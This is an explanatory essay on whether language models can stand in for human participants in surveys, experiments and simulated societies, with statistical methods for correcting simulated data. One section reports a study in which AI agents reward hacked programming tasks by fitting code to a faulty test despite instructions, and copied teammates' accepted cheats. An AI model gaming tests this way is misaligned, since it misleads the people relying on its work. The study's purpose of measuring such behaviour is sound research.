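Even if a model's training data describes an experiment, the model may not behave like the participants. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who expects the other player to take the safe 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People mostly ask for 17, 18 or 19, which suggests that they think one to three steps ahead.

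Nearly all the models and methods that Gao and colleagues tried failed to reproduce the distribution of human choices. They failed for varied, hard-to-predict reasons, including the language of the prompt and the role the model played. A wrong distribution also makes treatment effects in such a game hard to predict. For example, if the organisers halved the bonus, the change in requests would depend on how many steps ahead the players think.

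*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that extends this kind of test to a range of classic findings. The team rebuilt 12 human studies and scored simulations on 45 hypotheses, all supported by later research with people. This reduces the risk of penalising a simulation for failing to reproduce a false finding. They ran ten models with four kinds of prompt, using 6,588 simulated participants for each combination.

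Their main score is the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about an effect:

$$\pi_{h,+}\pi_{a,+} + \pi_{h,-}\pi_{a,-} + \pi_{h,0}\pi_{a,0}$$

Each $\pi$ is the probability, given the data, that the effect is positive, negative or absent in humans ($h$) or in the simulation ($a$). An uninformative simulation, assigning a probability of one third to each possibility, would score one third. Overall scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. Of the individual tests, 25% scored above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1, so the simulations were often clearly right or clearly wrong.

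When the experiment on people found a positive or negative effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right and the sizes could be compared, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size. Overestimates were more common, but there were also many underestimates. In a study of students' comfort with campus drinking, people rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable than themselves, while the median simulated gap was 0.63. Halving every simulated effect might work for American survey experiments, but it would make this underestimate worse.

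The most famous failure concerned framing. People tend to prefer a certain outcome when a choice is described in terms of gains, and a gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. The simulated participants often preferred the certain outcome in both cases. The experiment dates from 1981 and has been written about extensively, so the models' training data surely included it.

These scores are lower than one would expect from the Cui study, partly because the benchmark includes economic games and many of its models were small or inexpensive. Larger models may do better, though the benchmark's highest overall score went to GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in its family. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments from operations management. The smallest Qwen model failed on six of them, while the largest reproduced seven.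 Nearly every model failed on at least one, most often an experiment on how waiting time affects purchases.

More elaborate personas did not reliably help either. Telling a model to act as a human participant improved its agreement with people on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on 15 others. Adding demographic details raised the average score by 0.034. Adding a life story as well barely changed the average, though scores rose on some hypotheses and fell on others.

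## How can simulated and human data be combined validly?

A model that reproduces one experiment may fail on the next, so researchers who use simulations often collect some answers from people as well. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they use those answers. Hullman and colleagues distinguish three approaches. In *substitution*, researchers compare the model with people on some questions and, if the match looks good, use simulated answers alone for others. In *piloting*, they simulate first to decide what to test on people. In *statistical correction*, they ask a sample of people the question they care about and use the answers to remove the model's bias from the estimate. Only correction comes with a mathematical guarantee, but so far it has not greatly reduced the number of human participants researchers need.

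### What substitution requires

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, identify two conditions that must hold before a researcher can replace human answers with a model's and leave the rest of the analysis unchanged.

One is that there is no training leakage, which would make the model look more accurate in tests than it will be in use. Let $T_s$ be 1 if scenario $s$ was in the training text and $D_s$ be 1 if the researcher tested the model on it. In simplified notation, the condition is

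$$P(T_s = 1 \mid D_s = 1) = P(T_s = 1)$$

so the tested scenarios are no likelier than the rest to have been in the training text. This holds if the model has read none of them. It also holds if the researcher lists every relevant scenario in advance, for example by varying the number of players and the stakes in a game, and picks the test cases at random. Few researchers take such care. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, in which only the study by Hewitt and colleagues set the model's predictions for new scenarios against human predictions.

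The other condition is that the model's errors leave the target averages unchanged. Means, treatment effects and regression coefficients can all be defined as the value $\theta$ that makes some average equal zero. If $g_\theta$ is the quantity averaged, $V$ the expected human answer for a given person and question $X$, and $\hat V$ the expected simulated answer, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[g_\theta(\hat V, X) - g_\theta(V, X)\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

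For a simple mean $\mu$, the quantity averaged is $V - \mu$, so simulated and human answers only need to have the same average. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. A regression also requires the errors to be unrelated to the characteristics in the analysis.

Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with a regression of donations on party affiliation:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Z + \eta$$

Here $Y$ is the donation, $Z$ is 0 for Democrats and 1 for Republicans, and $\eta$ is the variation that party doesn't explain. Say that Democrats really give $20 on average and Republicans $22, so $\beta_1$ is 2. The model's predictions are $1 too low for Democrats and $1 too high for Republicans. With equal numbers in each party, the overall average is still exactly right, at $21. But the simulated party averages are $19 and $23, so the regression returns a gap of $4. With $\varepsilon$ as the model's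 error, the simulated coefficient is

$$\tilde\beta_1 = \beta_1 + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z, \varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)} = 2 + \frac{0.5}{0.25} = 4$$

Errors of about 5% have doubled the coefficient. If the model overestimated by $5 for everybody, the gap would still be correct. So the pattern of the errors can matter more than their size, and simulation errors tend to follow patterns. Even the richer simulations in Park and colleagues' study tied attitudes too closely to ideology.

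*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem in models that label documents for social scientists. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration by Egami's team in which the labels were 90% accurate, but a regression using them was off by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, contained it in only about 40%.

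According to a proof by Ludwig and colleagues, researchers could safely use a model's answers in every analysis only if the model made no errors. A particular analysis can tolerate some errors, but researchers need human answers to the question being studied to check whether it does. Without them, the result can depend heavily on arbitrary choices. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good or bad news for a company, using nine prompts each. The choice of model and prompt changed the size, and sometimes the direction, of the estimated relationship between the labels and later share returns.

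### Correcting the model with a human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a small human sample with many model predictions and corrects for the model's errors. It starts from an identity. If $Y$ is a person's answer and $f(X)$ is the model's prediction from that person's profile, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] + \mathbb{E}[Y - f(X)]$$

The average answer equals the average prediction plus the average amount by which answers exceed predictions. Researchers can estimate the average prediction cheaply from many profiles. To estimate the average difference, they need people for whom they have both an answer and a prediction.

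Imagine a survey on support for a new tax. Researchers ask 200 randomly chosen people, and 52% are in favour. From the same 200 people's profiles, the model predicts 60% support. The researchers also have profiles, but no answers, for 10,000 other people from the same population, and for them the model predicts 61%. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j)}_{0.61} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)}_{0.52 - 0.60} = 0.53$$

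where $n$ is 200, $N$ is 10,000 and $\tilde X_j$ are the profiles of the people nobody asked.

The same sum can be rearranged as 0.52 + (0.61 − 0.60). The model's bias is in both 0.61 and 0.60, so it cancels. The remaining 0.01 is a hint that the 200 people happen to be slightly less favourable to the tax than the population, so the estimate rises by one percentage point to allow for that.

This works no matter how biased the model is, as long as the two groups come from the same population and nobody trained the model on the 200 answers. It doesn't correct for an unrepresentative human sample. If the 200 are volunteers from an online panel who dislike taxes more than other people with the same profiles, the corrected estimate will overstate how much the population dislikes taxes.

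Egami and colleagues propose *design-based supervised learning* for samples in which some people were more likely than others to be asked. The method subtracts the average error from the model's estimate, weighting each person's error by the inverse of their chance of selection. If researchers deliberately sample pensioners at twice the usual rate, each pensioner's error counts half as much. Researchers must therefore know each person's chance of selection, as they do when they draw the sample themselves. With a simple random sample, the estimate for a mean is the same as the one above.

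A model can also be so inaccurate that its predictions mostly add noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore introduced a weight $\lambda$ on the predictions:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = 0.52 + \lambda\,(0.61 - 0.60)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the researcher ignores the model, and at $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is 0.53 as before. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible.

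### Why the gain depends on the correlation

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how much precision the predictions can add. The variance of the weighted estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda r\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\left(1+\frac{n}{N}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the answers and the predictions, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. The first term in the brackets comes from the human answers alone. The second is the noise that the predictions take away by moving with the answers, and the third is the noise that they add. The total is smallest when

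$$\lambda = \frac{r\,\sigma_Y}{(1+n/N)\,\sigma_f}$$

Substituting this value gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - r^2\frac{N}{N+n}\right), \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - r^2\frac{N}{N+n}}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of people a researcher would have to ask, without using a model, to get an equally precise estimate. For the tax survey, with 200 people and 10,000 further predictions, $n_{\text{eff}}$ depends on the correlation as follows.

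| Correlation between predictions and answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.35 | 227 |
| 0.5 | 265 |
| 0.7 | 385 |
| 0.9 | 971 |

The formula does not include the model's overall bias. A model whose predictions are 20 points too high for everyone is as useful as one that is right on average, if both are equally good at distinguishing supporters from opponents. That ability lets researchers notice that chance has put too many opponents in their sample. If the model gives everybody the same prediction, the 10,000 extra predictions cannot reveal this imbalance, and the estimate stays at 52%.

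More predictions can't make up for a weak correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 10,000 predictions to an unlimited number raises the effective sample size only from 265 to 267.

Simulations are bad at telling individuals apart. In the study by Peng and colleagues, digital twins were built from more than 500 answers per person, and their answers to new questions had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real people's answers. If the correlation were the same in the tax survey, the predictions would help as much as eight extra participants.

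The same limit applies to experiments. Researchers can correct the average in each condition and then subtract one from the other. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives estimators for randomised experiments that remain unbiased even in small samples. When researchers correct each condition separately, the relevant correlation is between the predictions and answers of individuals within a condition. The correlation of 0.85 in the study by Hewitt and colleagues does not directly help here, because it compares the sizes of different effects. A model may correctly predict that one charity letter will raise more than another without being able to predict which recipients will give.

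### The gains so far

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) propose treating simulated answers as "potentially informative observations" alongside human ones. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska's team added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, the effective sample size rose to at most 11,275.

The study estimated causal effects, but the formula for a simple mean gives a sense of how good the predictions were. Setting $n_{\text{eff}}$ to 11,275 gives

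$$r^2 = \left(1 - \frac{10{,}000}{11{,}275}\right) \times \frac{110{,}000}{100{,}000} \approx 0.124, \qquad r \approx 0.35$$

At that correlation, even unlimited predictions would raise the effective sample size to only about 11,420. The 100,000 predictions added as much precision as 1,275 more human participants would have, so they save money only if each prediction costs less than about 1.3% of the cost of a participant, or about 4 cents if a participant costs $3.

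In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested whether human answers could correct simulated ones on three survey questions, about calorie intake, living standards and the Supreme Court. They simulated answers in four ways, two with prompts and two with fine-tuned models. Without correction, the simulated averages missed the true ones by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correcting them with answers from 100 people reduced the errors to between 3% and 5%.

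Most of that improvement must have come from the human answers. The weight $\lambda$ on the predictions averaged only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain averages of the 100 human answers. The effective sample size rose by 1% to 14%, equivalent to 1 to 14 more people. Giving the predictions full weight reduced it in every case, by as much as 73%. All the models in this study were small or inexpensive, and better models may achieve more.

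Correcting the overall average also doesn't guarantee accurate figures for particular groups. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted the calorie predictions to fit the corrected average, the error fell for six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A researcher who wants a reliable figure for women needs to correct it with women's answers.

Better models will raise the correlation only up to a point, because people don't always repeat their own answers. Hullman and colleagues add that a person's views on one political issue may reveal little about their views on another.

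### Would the human sample have been enough?

Hullman and colleagues object to statistical correction because a human sample large enough to measure the model's errors reliably may also be large enough to answer the research question on its own. Cummins raised a similar objection to tuning a model's settings on human data.

For small surveys, the objection is mostly right. *PPI++* promises an estimate that is never worse than the human sample alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this promise holds only for large samples. Researchers have to estimate the best $\lambda$ from the same few human answers, and a bad estimate makes the result less precise. For normally distributed data and unlimited predictions, the method beats the human average only if

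$$|r| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

With 20 people, the correlation must exceed 0.24 for the model to help, so a model with a correlation of 0.2 would make the estimate worse. With 200 people, the threshold falls to 0.07 and the same model would help, but only as much as adding about eight people. Using the same answers to choose $\lambda$ and to calculate the margin of error can make the margin too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by choosing $\lambda$ on one half of the sample and applying it to the other, but this raises the threshold for 200 people to 0.10.

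Correction is more useful when the study is large or each answer is expensive. A gain of 13% is equivalent to adding 26 people to a survey of 200, and few researchers would set up a simulation to avoid recruiting 26 people. In a survey of 10,000, the same gain is equivalent to adding 1,300. The researcher doesn't have to measure the model's bias precisely before using the model, because the margin of error already includes the uncertainty in the correction.

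Correction is most useful when the model's predictions are accurate. Ludwig and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 descriptions of US congressional bills, had models label the bills' topics, and corrected the results with human labels for 250 of them. On average across the models, prompts and regressions they tried, the corrected estimates were more accurate than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Correction may help less with simulated people, because it is harder to predict a person's opinion of a tax from their age and job than a bill's topic from its description.

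The correction also protects against a problem Cummins documented, that researchers can get almost any result by choosing the right settings. After correction, every model and prompt estimates the same human quantity, so a poor choice makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Researchers who use only human data don't need this protection, because they have no prompt to choose.

The predictions don't have to come from a language model either. Mani and colleagues point out that the corrected mean is the same as the difference estimator, an older tool from survey statistics, and that the version with a tuned $\lambda$ is the same as the generalised regression estimator, which dates from the 1970s. Survey statisticians have long used these methods with ordinary predictions from characteristics such as age and region. A language model is therefore worth adding only if it improves on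 those predictions, but the gains above were measured against human samples used without any predictions.

### Simulating first, then asking people

A model that predicts individuals too poorly to make an estimate more precise may still help researchers decide what to study. They can simulate many versions of an experiment and run only the most promising on people. If the simulation is wrong, they may waste money testing poor versions, but their conclusions will still rest on human data.

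How much money a pilot study saves depends on how well it identifies hypotheses worth testing further. Small human pilots are unreliable because their results are noisy. Simulated pilots can be as large as the researcher likes, which reduces the noise, but they introduce bias. Hullman and colleagues point out that most effects in social science are small and most candidate hypotheses are false, so even a slight bias can produce many false leads. The high rate of false positives in the study by Cui and colleagues suggests this too.

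In a study by Manning and colleagues of scenarios such as bargaining over a mug and bidding in an auction, a language model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects. The two it got wrong were among the smaller effects. This is encouraging for large effects, but it is weak evidence about people because Manning's team used language models as both the scientist and the subjects, as Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) note in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*.

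A simulated pilot can also lead researchers to discard good ideas without knowing it. A charity that simulates responses to 50 letters and sends only the best five to real donors never learns whether the other 45 would have worked. It could estimate how often it rejects good letters by also sending a few of the rejected ones, chosen at random. Hullman and colleagues want laboratories to publish their simulated pilots alongside the human results, which would gradually show how far researchers can trust simulated rankings in each field.

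Simulations may be more useful for finding faults in a questionnaire. Hazra and colleagues built a tool that gives a draft study to 50 personas and examines the reasoning the model writes before each answer. One draft question asked how often people thought they had encountered online content made or substantially modified with AI in the past 30 days. A persona who knew little about AI reasoned that it would be bad at spotting such content and answered "rarely", while one who knew a lot expected to be good at it and answered "often". The question therefore mixed up how much AI content people see with how much they recognise. The tool suggested asking about content that respondents *believed* was made with AI, whether or not they could be certain.

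Once a researcher has seen the two readings, they can confirm that the question allows both by rereading it, so for this purpose it doesn't matter whether real people would answer "rarely" or "often". In a comparison with human pilots, the tool produced more new and higher-quality criticisms at a similar or lower cost. Twelve researchers who tried it on their own studies found it useful, and it often identified problems that they had otherwise found only through human pilots or interviews. Better data from the revised questions would be stronger evidence than their approval.

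If the personas interpret a question in two conflicting ways, that is a good reason to rewrite it. Real people may still disagree about what a question means even when all 50 personas understand it the same way, because simulated people agree with one another too much.

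## What do simulated societies show?

Simulated survey respondents and experimental subjects mostly answer alone. In a simulated society, agents read and respond to one another, so an error in one agent's behaviour can affect all the others. Such errors are also harder to correct, because statistical correction needs human answers to the same question, and researchers rarely have data from a real society that faced the same situation.

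### A town of 25 agents

*Generative Agents* describes Smallville, a virtual town whose 25 residents ran on ChatGPT. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each resident, covering their job and relationships with other residents. Models in 2023 could not fit a resident's whole history in a single prompt, so the researchers built software around ChatGPT to select what each resident would remember.

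The software recorded everything a resident experienced as a list of sentences called the memory stream. When the resident had to act, the software selected memories that were recent, important or relevant to the situation and put them in the prompt. The model also drew broader conclusions from these memories, a step called reflection. For instance, it might conclude that a neighbour who keeps asking about the resident's work has become a friend. To plan the resident's day, the model wrote a rough outline and broke it into smaller actions, then changed the plan in response to events such as breakfast burning on the stove. The software added the conclusions and plans to the memory stream, where they could influence later decisions.

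The researchers then told one resident that she wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the residents passed on invitations, made new acquaintances, asked one another on dates to the party and turned up together at the right time. The host could have forgotten to invite people, and the guests could have forgotten to come. In an ordinary video game, a programmer would have had to script all of this behavior.

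The party shows that software of this kind can spread news through a group and turn it into coordinated action, but it provides little evidence about how news travels in a real town. The model was presumably trained on many stories in which characters who hear about a party go to it, and its post-training favours agreeable replies, so the simulated residents might well have turned up even if most real neighbours would have stayed at home.

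The study mainly measured believability. The researchers interviewed the residents about their memories, plans and reactions, and crowd-workers rated how believable their answers were. Versions of the software without memory, reflection or planning did worse, so the ratings show that each component made the characters more convincing. But the crowd-workers rated only individual characters, and nobody compared Smallville with a real town. The researchers did not claim otherwise, and likened their agents to animated Disney characters.

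### Why a convincing agent doesn't validate a society

Later studies often relied on similar evidence for larger claims. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of interacting language-model agents that aimed to reproduce human social behaviour. Twenty-two relied chiefly on subjective assessments, and 15 of those used no other evidence. Some asked raters whether a conversation seemed human, some argued that the outcome resembled a familiar social pattern, and some had one language model judge the output of another. A single person classified the studies, and the review covers only work found up to March 2025, so the proportion may be different now.

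A simulated society can behave differently from a real one even when each agent in it is believable. Suppose that everybody who spreads a rumour tells three new people, and that real people pass on what they hear 30% of the time. Each spreader then produces 0.9 new spreaders on average, and the rumour dies out. If simulated people pass it on 40% of the time, each spreader produces 1.2 new ones, and the rumour keeps growing until spreaders run out of new people to tell. Nobody could detect this error by reading the transcripts, because real people sometimes pass on rumours and sometimes keep them to themselves.

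Such an error occurred in one of the reviewed studies, where early likes and dislikes on a post influenced agents more than they influence people. Larooij and Törnberg therefore want researchers to test whatever the simulation is supposed to explain. To study how a feed's algorithm changes what people share, for example, researchers need to compare how often agents and real users share similar posts they see, because natural-sounding posts are little evidence that agents share as people do.

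### How 24 agents came to agree on a letter

The naming game is simple enough to show what evidence about a simulated society can and can't establish. Two agents at a time each pick a letter, and they score points if their letters match. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave 24 copies of the same model a choice of ten letters, listed in a new random order each time. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions, and the prompt described a game between two players without mentioning a population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population used one letter by round 15, with 24 pairings per round. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

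Barrie and Törnberg suspect that the models were reproducing material about such games from their training data. They argued that disguising the letters as unusual symbols wouldn't rule this out, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable. They also objected that agents discarded all other words after a match. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that this rule treats all words alike, so it can't explain why populations favour some of them.

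The group's preference for M is the most informative part of the experiment, because the researchers could trace where it came from. With only the letters Q and M available, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time in its first interaction, a rate indistinguishable from chance. Agents nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch. But by the third interaction, an agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Overall, M's share rose to 56%. As M became more common, agents matched on it more often and kept it, until every agent used it.

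Nothing in the research literature would lead a model to prefer M after that history. The standard theory treats the letters as equivalent, so it predicts that each is equally likely to win. Recall of published results is therefore a poor explanation for the bias, though it could explain why the agents converge at all.

### What would separate interaction from recall?

Researchers can test whether a group outcome comes from recall or interaction by changing something that affects the group but that no agent can see. What a model recalls depends on its prompt, so if the prompt contains no hint of the change and the outcome still shifts, the shift must come from interaction.

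Population size is a useful thing to vary in these simulations. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had populations of different sizes choose between two words. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. For the larger populations, the researchers used choice probabilities extracted from the model instead of calling it for every move, but they checked that the two methods gave similar results. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) similarly varies who is connected to whom.

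This answers only part of the objection. Interaction explains how the agents' habits add up to a group outcome, but the habits, such as keeping a letter that worked, could still come from training text about coordination games. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) adds that the experimenters supplied the motive by prompting each agent to maximise its points and awarding points for matching. Such rewards are known to produce conventions.

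*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) took away the rewards, which removed both the motive to agree and an obvious clue to what kind of game it was. The GPT-4o agents still came to share a label, so it is less likely that they agreed because they recognized a famous game. This doesn't show that they formed anything like a human convention, since language models readily continue patterns in the text they have just read, and that alone could produce agreement.

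Anagnou and Salge propose more general tests. Researchers should check that behaviour becomes more uniform, remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another to see whether the pattern disappears, and rerun the simulation to see whether it can settle on different outcomes. Comparing a model before and after post-training could then show where a tendency came from.

None of these tests would show that people behave in the same way. To show that, researchers would have to record their predictions, then have both people and agents play a new game while varying something like the size of the group. The comparisons so far are discouraging. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn an established convention. In the simulations, the minority needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was the established convention. Flint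 Ashery and colleagues say that their agents are not proxies for human participants.

### One persona in three formats

The differences between models raise the worry that a group outcome may depend on details no researcher would think to report. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

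Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a game. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. Only the persona's layout changed, from a paragraph of prose to a bulleted list or a table, and each version was repeated 30 times. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a bulleted list than when it was in prose. A researcher could therefore report that strategic agents learn to cooperate, or that they don't, depending on whether they happened to write the persona in prose or bullets.

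| Model | Largest gap in cooperation between persona formats |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 point |

A researcher who checked only DeepSeek would have concluded that the layout doesn't matter. DeepSeek's stability doesn't make it a better model of people either, since a simulation can give the same wrong answer in every layout.

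Describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation, but changing how the agents' memory of earlier rounds was presented mostly moved it by less than 10 points. Turn order may also matter, because when agents post one after another, the others can read the first agent's opinion before writing, which they can't do if everyone posts at once. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* argues that such scheduling choices can dominate the results, but Ye and colleagues list the order of interactions as something to vary without testing it.

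A robustness audit varies these choices and reports which conclusions survive. Ye and colleagues separate changes to the simulated situation from changes to how the prompt describes it, because sensitivity means something different in each case. They also simulated 100 social media users with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When connections between like-minded users were slightly more common at the start, the share of interaction between users who agreed rose from 46% to 54%, changing the conversation from mostly mixed to mostly like-minded. Real networks also differ in this way, so the result may hold for some networks and not others. But the layout of a persona description has no counterpart in a real person. If putting the description in bullet points makes simulated people less cooperative, that is evidence about how the model responds to prompts, not about human cooperation.

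Ye and colleagues expect researchers to test only the choices that matter most for their claim. Cost is a weaker reason to skip these tests than it may seem. Larooij and Törnberg's example, with 100 agents and 100,000 model calls, would cost about $5 per run at the lowest OpenAI prices of June 2025, though larger models and longer prompts would cost far more.

### Adding one rule at a time

An audit shows whether a pattern is stable, but not what causes it. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (September 2026) proposes adding the suspected cause to the simulation and measuring what changes.

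One of its examples concerns residential segregation. The outcome is the difference between the rates at which white and Black households leave a neighbourhood. Researchers first build a version in which households can move and the difference has room to grow or shrink. They then add one sentence to every household's profile, such as a dislike of being in the minority, and record in advance which way they expect the outcome to move. Each run with the rule has a matching run without it, using the same model, profiles and starting conditions. With $Y_i^{\text{rule}}$ and $Y_i^{\text{base}}$ as the outcomes of the two runs in pair $i$, the estimated effect is the average difference:

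$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^{\text{rule}} - Y_i^{\text{base}}\right)$$

The pairs cover several models and several wordings of the rule, so the estimate doesn't depend on any single model or wording. Finally, the researchers read the records of what agents did to check whether the outcome came about the way they proposed.

Across four simulated worlds, 12 of 23 rules had effects whose 90% intervals lay entirely in the predicted direction. If no rule had any effect, about one such result would be expected by chance. But some conclusions depended on the wording. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, stating a dislike of inequality raised or lowered contributions depending on how it was phrased.

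The records of behaviour also showed that one explanation was wrong. In a simulation of how cooperation spreads from person to person, some rules changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did. These rules worked, but the spread of cooperation between agents can't have been the reason. The final pattern alone would not have shown this.

The method can show what a rule does inside the simulation. Human data are still needed to determine whether real households dislike being in the minority, and whether they act on that dislike as readily as an agent that has just been instructed to. The method is proposed as a way to screen explanations before testing them on people.

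### When the agents are the subject

This uncertainty about people doesn't matter if researchers want to know how AI agents behave in groups. Companies increasingly use teams of agents to write software, for example, so a simulated team can be very similar to a real one.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether such agents learn to cheat from one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Across 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid used programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution fails. Vaid instructed agents not to write code to fit the test and to report a task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report the problem.

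Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

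To find out why, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the information about it in the record. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so approval was part of the reason. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. The agents probably treated the record both as permission to cheat and as a worked example of how to pass.

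The main uncertainty is how far these results extend to other models and tasks. About 80% of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and adding more copies gives no evidence about other models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but the ranking of models may differ elsewhere. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

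In the largest experiment, which used networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But Vaid randomised only which agents were next to the planted cheater, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments that changed the record. The cheating also spread on only one of the two problems tested. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

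Vaid compares the results with research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so. The resemblance is weak evidence about people, because a model that tends to reuse code from its prompt would copy the cheat whether or not human colleagues would, and because the one Claude model tested never copied it.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and looked like a chance to watch a society of agents outside the laboratory. Agents debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February.

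Many of the agents were not acting alone. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts how security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents, and how a flaw let people post as any agent they liked. Li then tried to tell which agents ran by themselves. Their software typically woke them every few hours, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt one at any moment. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

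$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores 0.25, while one that posts in bursts separated by long silences can score above 1. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classifies the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as influenced by people. Li traced six viral phenomena to their first posts, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent.

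Timing is only an indirect sign of whether an agent is acting on its own. A technical fault can make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and an agent that posts regularly can be following instructions its owner wrote. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but even rough figures undermine the headlines. Treating Crustafarianism as something AI agents invent on their own would require good reason to think that people weren't directing them.

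Moltbook is also a poor model of human social networks, though it shares some of their broad features. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that in the first three and a half days a few accounts produced much of the activity and two accounts were on average about three steps apart, as in many human networks. But 93.5% of comments received no reply, and 34.1% of messages were exact copies of viral templates. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) likewise found an unusual structure, in which an agent's contacts were very often in contact with one another, yet well-connected agents dealt mainly with poorly connected ones.

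The posts that drew the most attention may be better evidence about the people who ran the agents than about the agents. To separate the owners' influence from the agents' own behavior, researchers would need to know what each owner told their agent to do, and that information isn't in the public posts.

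## What can be learned about events and people that nobody can observe?

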